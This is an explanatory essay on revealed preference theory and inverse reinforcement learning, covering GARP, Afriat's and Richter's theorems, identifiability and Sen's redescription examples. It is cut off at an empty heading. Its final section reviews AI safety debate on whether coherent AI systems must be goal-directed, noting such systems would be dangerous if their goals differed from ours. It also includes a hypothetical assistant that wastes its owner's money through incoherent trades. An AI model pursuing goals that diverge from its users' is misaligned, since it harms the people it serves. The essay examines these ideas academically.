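# What economic rationalizability results imply about inferring goals from observed behaviour

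## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inferring a goal from behaviour means recording what an agent does, assuming that it acts to get what it wants, and looking for wants that would have produced those actions. Economists do this with consumers and call the subject revealed preference theory. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and the agents they study are more often drivers, animals or people showing a robot what to do. Economists express the inferred wants as a utility function and IRL researchers as a reward function, both of which give higher scores to outcomes the agent wants more.

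The economic tradition is the older one. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces it to two papers by Paul Samuelson, from 1938 and 1948, and to the principle that a shopper who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals a preference for x over y. The 1938 paper added a consistency requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y must not reveal one for y over x on another occasion. In 1950, Houthakker extended this requirement to rule out longer cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every possible price, which nobody knows in practice. In 1967, Afriat worked out what a finite list of purchases can show.

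Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell formalized it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing, and to teach a machine a skill by inferring the reward behind an expert's performance. Control engineers had worked on a version of the problem earlier. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kalman asked in 1964 which functions a given control law (a rule for steering a physical system) optimizes.

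Researchers in these traditions borrowed less from each other than one might expect. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call revealed preference theory similar in spirit to IRL and add that economists have made little use of IRL in it. The closest link is between IRL and dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that researchers in the two fields independently derived nearly the same formulas.

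### Why look for a goal at all

Predicting behaviour in familiar situations often doesn't require knowing people's goals. Tabulating what people do in each situation, or training a program to copy them, may be enough. These methods are less reliable in new situations.

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain hardly any evidence about what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners want from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what people with those wants would do under other taxes. In the computed results, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol made most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Concluding that most citizens would be better off requires comparing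 what people would get with what they want, which a sales forecast alone does not do.

Another reason to infer a goal is to build systems that serve people whose wants nobody can write down. For example, it is easier to show a robot how to scramble an egg than to write a reward function for the task. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the function improved global route quality by 16–24%.

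Some people infer a goal because they need to know what an agent wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requires much more of an inferred reward than imitation does. A reward that the demonstrator never had can still be useful for imitation, but it fails as an account of the demonstrator's motives. The Google Maps result is therefore good evidence about the routes but weaker evidence about the travellers, since a function could recommend good routes and still be wrong about why people like them.

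### Choices, menus and utility

*Classical Abstract Choice Theory* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) divides every revealed preference problem into two parts, data and theory. The data are choice data, which record what someone chose and the menu, the set of things they could have chosen. Economists also call the menu a "budget set", because in a shop it is whatever the shopper can afford. The menu matters as much as the choice, because a customer who leaves a café with tea has shown a preference for tea only if the café offered something else.

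The usual theory is that the person has a preference and picks what she prefers. Technically, a preference is a relation, "at least as good as", that is complete and transitive. Complete means that she can compare any two options. Transitive means that if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee is at least as good as cocoa, then tea is at least as good as cocoa. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options between which she is indifferent. For now, only the order of the numbers matters, so scoring tea 2 and coffee 1 describes the same preference as scoring tea 100 and coffee 1.

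To rationalize choice data is to give a utility function under which every observed choice was best on its menu, with ties allowed. For shopping data the condition takes a compact form. Suppose the shopper buys bundle xᵗ when prices are pᵗ, for a number of occasions t. Then the utility function U rationalizes the purchases if, on every occasion,

U(xᵗ) ≥ U(y) for every bundle y with pᵗ·y ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ,

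where pᵗ·y is the cost of y at that day's prices. In words, nothing that cost the same or less would have pleased her more.

This definition doesn't require her to calculate or to have any numbers in mind. If a utility function rationalizes her choices, she chooses as if she were maximizing it. Saying that it also describes a goal she has is a further claim.

### Goals that take time

Many choices matter mostly for what they lead to. For these both IRL researchers and econometricians use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting over time in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the present action. Take someone who decides once a year whether to replace her car. The model needs:

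- states, here "good car" and "worn car";
- actions, here "keep" and "replace";
- transition probabilities: a good car that she keeps has a one-half chance of being worn next year, a worn car that she keeps stays worn, and after a replacement next year's car is good;
- a reward for each action in each state: 3 for keeping a good car for the year, 1 for keeping a worn one, and −1 for replacing either (a new car's 3, less a price of 4);
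- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the weight she gives to next year relative to this year.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "keep a good car, always replace a worn one". (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, which causes some confusion when the two literatures meet.) The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the total reward she can expect from following it, with each further year counting β times as much as the one before:

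V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

An optimal policy makes this as large as possible from every state.

With a discount factor of β = 0.9, an owner who starts with a worn car replaces it, because replacing the car whenever it is worn has a value of about 14.8, while keeping the worn car forever has a value of 10. With β = 0.3, she keeps it, because replacing is worth less than 0.1 and keeping is worth about 1.4. Her choice changes because she is less patient, although her tastes in cars are the same.

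An observer trying to infer her goal sees her keep a worn car year after year. She may be impatient, as in the second calculation. Or she may be patient and not mind old cars, so that a year in a worn one also scores 3 and keeping it is again the best policy. Both explanations predict exactly the same record.

Each state works like a menu and each action like an option on it, but the utility of an option is now its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Because the agent's choices depend on this sum, an observer who wants to infer the reward has to separate it from the discounted future value. Much of the extra difficulty of IRL comes from having to do this.

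People also make choices that no optimal policy would include, so IRL needs an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. It might be perfect optimization, or optimization with some random error. Rationalizing behaviour in an MDP then means giving a reward function under which the observed actions are optimal or, if the model includes random error, have probabilities that match their observed frequencies.

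### Does anything fit, and how much fits?

Every result in either tradition raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether any utility or reward function in the allowed class fits the behaviour. If some possible behaviour would fit none of them, the theory has testable content, which is the set of behaviours it rules out. The second is how many functions fit. This is the question of identification, or how far ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would narrow down the function.

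The claim that a person maximizes some utility function rules out no behaviour until one adds a restriction. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) begins by pointing out that a constant utility function rationalizes every possible set of purchases, because any choice is optimal for a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere.

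A mild one will do. Suppose that more of any good is always better. If she buys x on a day when y was strictly cheaper, she could have had y with something added, so she must strictly prefer x. If on another day she buys y when x cost no more, she must like y at least as much as x. No utility function that is increasing in this sense can accommodate both purchases. (Afriat's theorem settles exactly which finite sets of purchases an increasing utility function can explain.)

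An example with only two options shows most clearly how the answers to the two questions combine. A woman goes to the same café on ten mornings. Tea and coffee are both on the menu each time, and an observer writes down which she orders, so there are 1,024 possible records. We will consider three theories about her.

On the whim theory, she has a fixed ranking of the two drinks, but on any morning a whim that nobody can observe may override it. All 1,024 records therefore fit the theory. The observer learns nothing about her ranking from any of them, because she could prefer tea, prefer coffee or be indifferent, and whims would account for any choices her ranking doesn't explain.

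Under the fixed-taste theory, she has one unchanging utility function that gives the two drinks different numbers, and she always orders the drink with the higher number. Only two records fit, all tea and all coffee, so the theory is very easy to reject. Suppose she orders tea every time. Utilities of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee fit her orders, but so do 100 and 1, or 1 and 0.999. These count as the same answer if the observer only wants the ranking. But ten mornings of tea can't show whether she would pay twice as much for tea or walk to another café for it, and neither could ten thousand. The utility numbers are only partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would leave more than one candidate. The candidates are also observationally equivalent, because they predict the same data.

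The third possibility arises if she orders at random, with the probability of each drink proportional to the exponential of its utility, and the observer keeps only the long-run share of tea. If that share is 70%, the utility of tea must exceed that of coffee by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Any share strictly between 0 and 100% corresponds to exactly one such difference. The theory therefore fits practically every share that could occur, yet it still determines the utility difference. This precision comes entirely from the assumption about how she randomizes, which the observer cannot test from the share of tea.

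A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee a precise answer, or vice versa. When someone reports that a reward function explains an agent's behaviour, it is worth asking what behaviour it could not have explained and, if they say the reward is unique, which assumption made it so.

IRL researchers recognised the identification problem from the start. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. *Recovering utility* (2023) argues that choice data may fail to recover a utility function even when a preference has only one utility representation, although decision theorists often treat uniqueness as a guarantee of recovery. One can find a sequence of utility functions that agree with larger and larger finite sets of choices but converge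 to a limit that is neither the utility function that generated the choices nor equivalent to it. Identification therefore gives an upper bound on what an observer could learn from unlimited data, and a real data set can fall well short of that bound however large it grows.

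## When can a set of choices be explained by some utility function?

If we know the prices and quantities of a set of purchases, we can test whether some increasing utility function explains them without assuming a particular form for it. We only need to calculate what each bundle would have cost at the prices on the other occasions.

Suppose a shopper has 5 to spend each day on apples and bread. On the first day apples cost 1 a kilo and bread costs 2, and on the second day the prices are swapped. She buys one kilo of apples and two of bread on the first day, and two kilos of apples and one of bread on the second. Each bundle costs 5 on the day she buys it and would have cost only 4 on the other day. If more is always better, she must strictly prefer what she buys to anything cheaper. Her first purchase therefore implies that she strictly prefers the first bundle to the second, and her second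 purchase implies the opposite, so no increasing utility function can explain both.

Now suppose she buys (3, 1) and then (1, 3). Each bundle again costs 5 on the day she buys it, but this time it would have cost 7 on the other day. An increasing utility function can explain these purchases, but only because she could not afford either bundle when she bought the other. The purchases don't reveal which bundle she prefers, so they cannot contradict each other.

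### From pairs to chains

For longer lists, let xᵢ be the bundle she buys on occasion i and pᵢ the prices she faces. Then xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if xⱼ would have cost no more than xᵢ on occasion i, that is, if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ. The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less. xᵢ is indirectly revealed preferred to xⱼ if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ.

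Chains matter because a shopper can contradict herself without any two of her purchases clashing. Here she has 2 to spend on each of three days, and buys one kilo of a different fruit each time:

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| Day 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | bananas |
| Day 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | cherries |

A shopper reveals a preference for apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples. Samuelson's weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so it does not rule out this cycle, but Houthakker's strong axiom does. The example needs three goods. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Rose with showing in 1958 that checking pairs of bundles is enough when there are only two goods.

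The strong axiom is a little too strict, though. If she faces the same prices twice and buys two different bundles that cost the same, each is revealed preferred to the other, and the strong axiom counts this as a contradiction. She may simply be indifferent. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, introduced under that name, allows for ties:

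if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, directly or indirectly, then xⱼ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

In other words, no chain of comparisons may lead back to its starting point if any comparison along the way is strict.

### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that GARP is necessary. If an increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases, then utility never rises along a chain, and it falls at every strict comparison, so a chain with a strict comparison in it cannot return to where it began. The surprising part is that GARP is also sufficient. This is Afriat's theorem, named after the author of *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1967. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following are equivalent:

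1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each per purchase, such that Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for all i and j.
3. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases.

(Concave means that a bundle halfway between two others scores at least the average of their scores, and likewise for other mixtures.)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a short derivation of the inequalities for smooth utility functions. Uᵢ is the utility of the bundle xᵢ, and λᵢ is the extra utility per unit of extra money on that occasion. If she buys some of every good, the extra utility per unit of each good must equal λᵢ times its price, because otherwise she would gain by moving money from one good to another. This gives the slope of the utility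 function at xᵢ. The right-hand side of the inequality is the height at xⱼ of the tangent drawn at xᵢ. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so Uⱼ cannot exceed that height.

In the apples and bread example, the two inconsistent purchases give U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive. The consistent purchases give U₂ ≤ U₁ + 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 2λ₂, which have many solutions, such as U₁ = U₂ = 5 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

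The hard part of the proof is to show that GARP always makes the inequalities solvable. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, do it by adding one purchase at a time. The argument is simplest when no two bundles ever cost exactly the same on an occasion when she bought one of them. (Ties take more care, and Afriat's original proof did not handle them correctly.)

First, she must have made some purchase when every other bundle on the list was too expensive. Otherwise, we could start with any bundle she bought, move to one that was cheaper at the time, then to one that was cheaper when she bought that second bundle, and so on. Because the list is finite, these steps would eventually form a loop of strict comparisons, which GARP rules out.

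Call this purchase n, and suppose the other purchases already have numbers that satisfy the inequalities among themselves. A low enough Uₙ satisfies every inequality with Uₙ on the left. Once Uₙ is fixed, in the remaining inequalities λₙ multiplies pₙ·(xⱼ − xₙ), which is positive because xⱼ was too expensive, so a large enough λₙ satisfies them all. A single purchase has no inequalities to satisfy, so we can start with one and build up to the full list.

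Once the numbers exist, they give a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all i, of Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ).

Each expression is linear and rises with every good, so their minimum is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. The inequalities ensure that U(xⱼ) = Uⱼ. For any bundle that cost no more than xⱼ on occasion j, the jth expression is at most Uⱼ, so the minimum is too. She therefore couldn't have afforded a bundle with higher utility than xⱼ.

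For the consistent purchases, if a is the amount of apples and b the amount of bread, the formula gives

U(a, b) = min{a + 2b, 2a + b}.

Both (3, 1) and (1, 3) score 5, and on each day nothing that costs 5 or less scores higher. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a function. If the other purchased bundles were too expensive on every occasion, as they were here, suitable numbers can rank the purchases in any order. Setting U₂ to 6 would also have worked, and would have ranked (1, 3) above (3, 1).

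Checking GARP is also quick. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of purchases, n, but a standard algorithm finds all the indirect comparisons in a number of steps proportional to n³. Alternatively, a linear programming solver can look for the Uᵢ and λᵢ.

Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), with an adversary's radar in place of the shopper. A drone's manoeuvres replace prices, the radar's responses replace purchases, and the observer wants to know whether the radar is optimizing anything. Classical IRL assumes the policy is optimal and looks for a reward that matches it, whereas Afriat's theorem lets the observer test that assumption first.

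### Where the test gets its content

A consumer's choices can fail GARP because one utility function must account for what she buys under several budgets. A single purchase always passes. So does any number of purchases at unchanged prices, however much her income varies, because she can never afford the more expensive of two bundles when she buys the cheaper one. For a failure to be possible, prices must change so that she could have bought some of her bundles on other occasions too. Even then, passing means little unless we know how often random purchases would also pass.

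Requiring the utility function to be concave adds nothing to the test. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) describes this as one of the theorem's more curious features. Suppose someone dislikes mixtures and would rather have either (4, 0) or (0, 4) than (2, 2). To reveal that she prefers (4, 0), she has to buy it when (2, 2) costs less. But the cost of (2, 2) is always halfway between the costs of the other two, so (0, 4) must then be cheaper still. Likewise, if she buys (0, 4) when (2, 2) costs less, (4, 0) must be cheaper still. Together the two purchases violate GARP, so no increasing utility function could produce the purchases that would reveal her dislike of mixtures.

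This argument depends on each good having a fixed price per unit. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that tax systems give workers budgets of a different shape. With a bent budget, she might afford (4, 0) and slightly more than (2, 2), but not (0, 4). She could then reveal her dislike of mixtures without violating GARP, which would make concavity testable. Dziewulski and colleagues report Reny's result that, even at ordinary prices, some infinite lists of purchases satisfy GARP but fit no increasing concave function.

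Afriat's theorem requires local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the consumer likes better. Every increasing utility function has this property. The assumption rules out constant utility functions, which would fit any list of choices. No stronger assumption is needed, because if any locally non-satiated utility function fits the choices, so does an increasing and concave one. Under local non-satiation, an observer can conclude that any bundle strictly cheaper than the chosen one was strictly worse, because the consumer could also have afforded every bundle sufficiently close to the cheaper one, and at least one of those was better than it.

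That step can fail when goods come only in whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, good A costs 3 and good B costs 2, and the consumer buys one A. Then the prices switch and she buys one B. This violates GARP because she bought each good when the other was cheaper. But she had 3 to spend each time, enough for only one item, and if she cares only about the number of items, both purchases were optimal. The apparent inconsistency arises because she had no use for the change. If she could have spent it on another good sold in any quantity, a utility maximizer's choices would again have satisfied GARP.

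### Near misses

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a long list of real purchases will rarely pass. The usual measure of how far a list falls short is the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. Polisson and Quah (2024) explain how it works in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. For a number e between 0 and 1, xᵢ counts as directly revealed preferred to xⱼ only if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e pᵢ·xᵢ, and as strictly preferred if the inequality is strict. Lowering e leaves fewer comparisons and so fewer chances of a contradiction. The index is the highest e for which the purchases satisfy GARP (or the supremum, since they may fail at the limit). Purchases that satisfy GARP without any adjustment score 1.

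In the inconsistent apples and bread purchases, each bundle cost 4 when she spent 5 on the other. For any e above 0.8, 4 is less than 5e and the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the two sides are equal, so neither comparison is strict and GARP holds, which makes the index 0.8. The function min{a + 2b, 2a + b} from the consistent purchases also fits these at e = 0.8, since it gives both (1, 2) and (2, 1) a score of 4, and no bundle that cost 4 or less on either day scores higher.

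Polisson and Quah interpret the shortfall as wasted money. If the shopper prefers one of the two bundles, then on one of the days she paid 5 for the other when her favourite cost 4. If she likes them equally, she wasted money on both days. Either way, on at least one day she could have done as well for 20% less.

Some missed savings don't count as waste in this sense. Suppose someone buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and later (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the bundles between the two days would cut her total bill from 10 to 8, the same saving as in the apples and bread case. But she still satisfies GARP and scores 1. Polisson and Quah point out that the second day might be a festival, when she could consistently want more food even if it is more expensive.

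Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, examined purchases by 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, milk and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled prices, so that relative prices varied by a factor of four. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP exactly. The other nine scored between 0.81 and 0.99, with only one below 0.9. In the experimenters' earlier analysis, a one-token error could explain the violations of at least five patients. Varian took the results as evidence that people maximize utility. They show that the violations were small, but random spending at the same prices might also have scored fairly well.

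A single score can also obscure how inconsistent the choices are. In a loop of two purchases, the index depends only on the milder of the two comparisons. In the apples and bread example, if one bundle had cost 4.90 instead of 4 when she spent 5 on the other, the index would have been 0.98, however blatant the other comparison was. Varian complained that the index gives little indication of which purchases cause the inconsistency, and proposed measures that score each purchase separately.

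### Menus without prices

Most choices are not between bundles at market prices, and Afriat's construction makes no sense for options that one can't add up or multiply, such as job offers. In 1966 Richter found a condition that applies to any menus of any options. As Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, set it out, the data give, for each observed menu A, the set c(A) of options that the person chooses from it, which may contain more than one. An option x is directly revealed preferred to y if x belongs to c(A) for some menu A that also contains y, and chains work as before. Richter's congruence axiom then requires that

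if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or indirectly, and y belongs to c(A) for a menu A that also contains x, then x belongs to c(A) as well.

Richter's theorem is that the choices satisfy this axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive preference for which c(A) is exactly the set of best options on every menu A.

Suppose a café customer accepts only tea when offered tea and coffee, but only coffee when offered tea, coffee and cocoa. Her first choice reveals a preference for tea over coffee. Congruence then requires her to accept tea whenever she accepts coffee from a menu that includes both. She doesn't accept tea from the second menu, so no preference fits her choices in Richter's sense.

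The theorem doesn't require more to be better. The word "exactly" gives it content, because it means that the options she turned down must be strictly worse than those she chose. An observer who sees only one order from each menu usually can't know that, since the customer might be indifferent between all the drinks and have picked one each time. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) contrasts the two theorems on this point. Richter's assumes that the observer sees everything the person would choose from each menu, while Afriat's needs only one choice per budget but relies on more being better.

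Nishimura and colleagues combine Afriat's single choices with Richter's general menus. They allow any dominance order in place of "more is better", where a dominance order is a ranking of some or all of the options that everyone is assumed to agree with. Choosing x then reveals a preference for x over everything on the menu and anything that an option on the menu dominates. If the dominance is strict, so is the revealed preference. Like GARP, their condition rules out loops of revealed preferences that include a strict comparison. They prove that it holds if and only if some preference that respects the dominance order rationalizes the choices. Under mild technical conditions, including a finite number of menus, a continuous utility function also rationalizes them. If the dominance order is "more of every good", the result is Afriat's theorem without concavity.

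Under a stronger dominance order, even a single choice can fail to be rationalizable. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a choice that amounts to betting on a fair coin. A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 1. Someone spends 2 on a heads ticket. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but she could have bought two tails tickets for the same money and had the same chance of winning twice as much. If the observer assumes that everyone prefers a larger prize at the same odds, no permitted preference explains her purchase.

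Sometimes there is no obvious dominance order. Nishimura and colleagues consider a policymaker choosing between positions on several issues. Her ideal position may be somewhere in the middle, so more is not necessarily better. If the observer knows nothing else about her views and sees only one choice per menu, any record of her choices fits some preference. The observer could assume that she agrees with a particular group whenever that group ranks one position above another, and then her choices could fail the test. But this would test two claims at once, that she has a stable preference and that it agrees with the group's, and the observer could not tell from a failure which claim was wrong.

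## Can any behaviour be described as maximising something?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising something if the utility function is unrestricted and the observer may choose it after seeing the behaviour. The observer can assume the agent was indifferent between all the options, describe the options in such detail that the agent can be said to have wanted exactly what it did, or rely on choices that could not have contradicted each other. Ruling out each of these methods requires a different restriction.

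### Ties

Banning constant utility functions, which make every choice optimal, would rule out little behaviour. An observer could still give a score of 1 to everything a person has ever chosen and 0 to everything else, so that each of her choices would have the top score whatever she chose.

A useful restriction has to limit ties between the things a person chose. The simplest one rules out all ties by assuming strict preference. A café customer who chooses tea over coffee, but chooses coffee when cocoa is also on offer, then contradicts herself even if the observer has seen only one order from each menu. But people are sometimes indifferent, and this assumption would count someone as inconsistent for taking the left-hand of two identical apples on Monday and the right-hand one on Tuesday. For shopping data, local non-satiation is enough, and it allows ties.

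Theories that assume more rule out more. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) considers a shopper whose utility is u(x₁) + u(x₂), with the same increasing and concave function u for both goods. This could describe someone who divides money between this month and next and doesn't discount the future. Suppose each unit for this month costs her 1, each unit for next month costs 2, and she buys one unit for this month and two for next, spending 5. Swapping the amounts would have given her the same utility for 4, leaving 1 to buy more. This single purchase refutes the theory, whereas no single purchase can violate GARP. She may still be maximising a different utility function, for example because she has a large bill due next month.

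### Wanting exactly what happened

Assuming strict preference does nothing to stop an observer who redescribes what the agent wants. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets the maximum possible score of 1 at every step, so it maximises its total utility. If some actions can end the process early, an agent might give up a point now for a longer run of points later. Setting every score after the first departure from the observed behaviour to 0 prevents this. A similar construction works for noisy behaviour, using the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward.

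To write this function down, the observer must already know what the agent would do in every situation, so the function gives the observer no new predictions.

The remedy is to settle on a description of the options before looking at the behaviour. If the reward of the car owner from the first section depends only on the state of her car and whether she keeps or replaces it, then keeping a worn car one year and replacing it in the same state the next can be optimal only if the two actions are equally good. An owner who kept track of the years could have a reason to alternate, but this description doesn't include them.

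A narrower description rules out more, and may rule out the true explanation. Suppose the reward depends only on which car she has. She would then keep a good car, which might wear out, only if she were at least as well off with a worn one, and replace a worn car only if she were at least as well off with a good one. So the ordinary policy of keeping a good car and replacing a worn one fits only if she doesn't care which she has. Her real reason for the policy is that cars cost money, but this reward leaves out the price.

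### The last apple

Choosing the description is hard because small details can matter to people. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his best-known example. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. In symbols, she chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, where x is nothing and y and z are apples. Her choices have the same form as the café customer's and violate the weak axiom, yet there is nothing odd about them. Taking the last apple and taking an apple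 while leaving another are different acts. She prefers the second to taking nothing, and taking nothing to the first.

In another of Sen's examples, the chooser learns something from the menu. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and he accepts. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have stayed at home. Adding cocaine to the menu reverses his choice between tea and staying at home, although he never wanted cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by separating what he chooses from what he cares about. He prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. He couldn't tell from the first invitation which kind of tea it would be, and he was willing to take the chance. From the second, he would have known that people take cocaine there.

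Both explanations are sensible, but an observer could explain away any contradiction by the same method. If an apple from a basket of two is a different option from an apple from a basket of three, and so on for every menu, then no option appears on two menus. The observer can then assign a value of 1 to whatever the person took and 0 to whatever she left, and any pattern of choices will count as maximising value.

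Some menus don't overlap even under an ordinary description. A woman who chooses one of two jobs, and later one of two flats, could not have contradicted herself. Testing her consistency requires options that appear in more than one menu, and one repeated option may not be enough. If she chooses once between tea and coffee and once between coffee and cocoa, any pair of choices fits a strict ranking. A third choice, between cocoa and tea, makes a contradiction possible, because she could choose tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. Even then, the observer has to assume that the tea on the third occasion is the same option as the tea on the first.

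Bossert and Suzumura keep the simple description of the options and state the norm separately. The observer lists which options the norm forbids on each menu, and a choice then only has to be the best of those that remain. In the apple example, the norm forbids y on the menu {x, y}, so a guest who takes nothing from that menu doesn't reveal that she prefers nothing to an apple. They allow almost any list, provided it leaves at least one permitted option on every menu. But an observer who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the guest turned down, and then a constant utility function would explain whatever she did. The observer therefore needs other evidence for the norm, such as the guest's own account or what other guests do with last apples. This supports Sen's point that the choices alone don't show which description to use.

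### Do coherent agents have goals?

AI safety researchers have argued about redescription because of the claim that very capable AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning that they will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The claim rests on what they call coherence arguments. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will pay a penny for each improvement, can trade her way back to the fruit she started with and be three pennies poorer. Proponents cite theorems to argue that an agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs a version of this argument, which concludes that advanced AI will be goal-directed.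 Such systems would be dangerous if their goals differed from ours.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that maximising expected utility doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning roughly like this:

1. Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

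The function U(h, a) establishes the first premise. The second rests on examples such as a robot that twitches on the ground, or one that always takes the option labelled "A". Neither seems to pursue a goal, although Shah relied on an intuitive idea of goal-directedness and gave no formal definition. Even the circular trader may be getting what it wants. Grace compares such cases to a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays again to come home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

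The argument is valid, but one way to resist its conclusion is to reject the first premise. If utility depends only on what the trader has at the end, and she always likes more money, then her circular trades don't maximise any such utility function, because refusing them all would have left her with the same fruit and three more pennies. But the coherence arguments don't supply this assumption about what she wants. The *Comment* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds Shah broadly correct but considers the issue more complex than he made it.

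Grace also accepts the logic, but argues that people draw too much from it. Coherence may make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. The possibility that a creature wants to perform an exact sequence of twitches doesn't make it likely that any creature does. This is right, but predictions about behaviour then depend on which utility functions are common among the agents we are likely to meet. Someone who thinks that AI systems will mostly care about outcomes such as money or clicks needs evidence about how people build and train them.

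Grace's other reply is that coherence applies to an agent's inner preferences as well as to its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. An outside observer can still call this behaviour coherent, since the program might like agreeing to things. But if it actually wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each decision, then it has a reason to change and its makers have a reason to change it.

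She expects such changes to be small. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for an exact sequence of trades. It then wastes less effort working against itself, so it pursues its original goals more effectively. She adds that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and it is not obvious that it would affect a system with nothing like preferences inside it.

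### Are preferences in the head?

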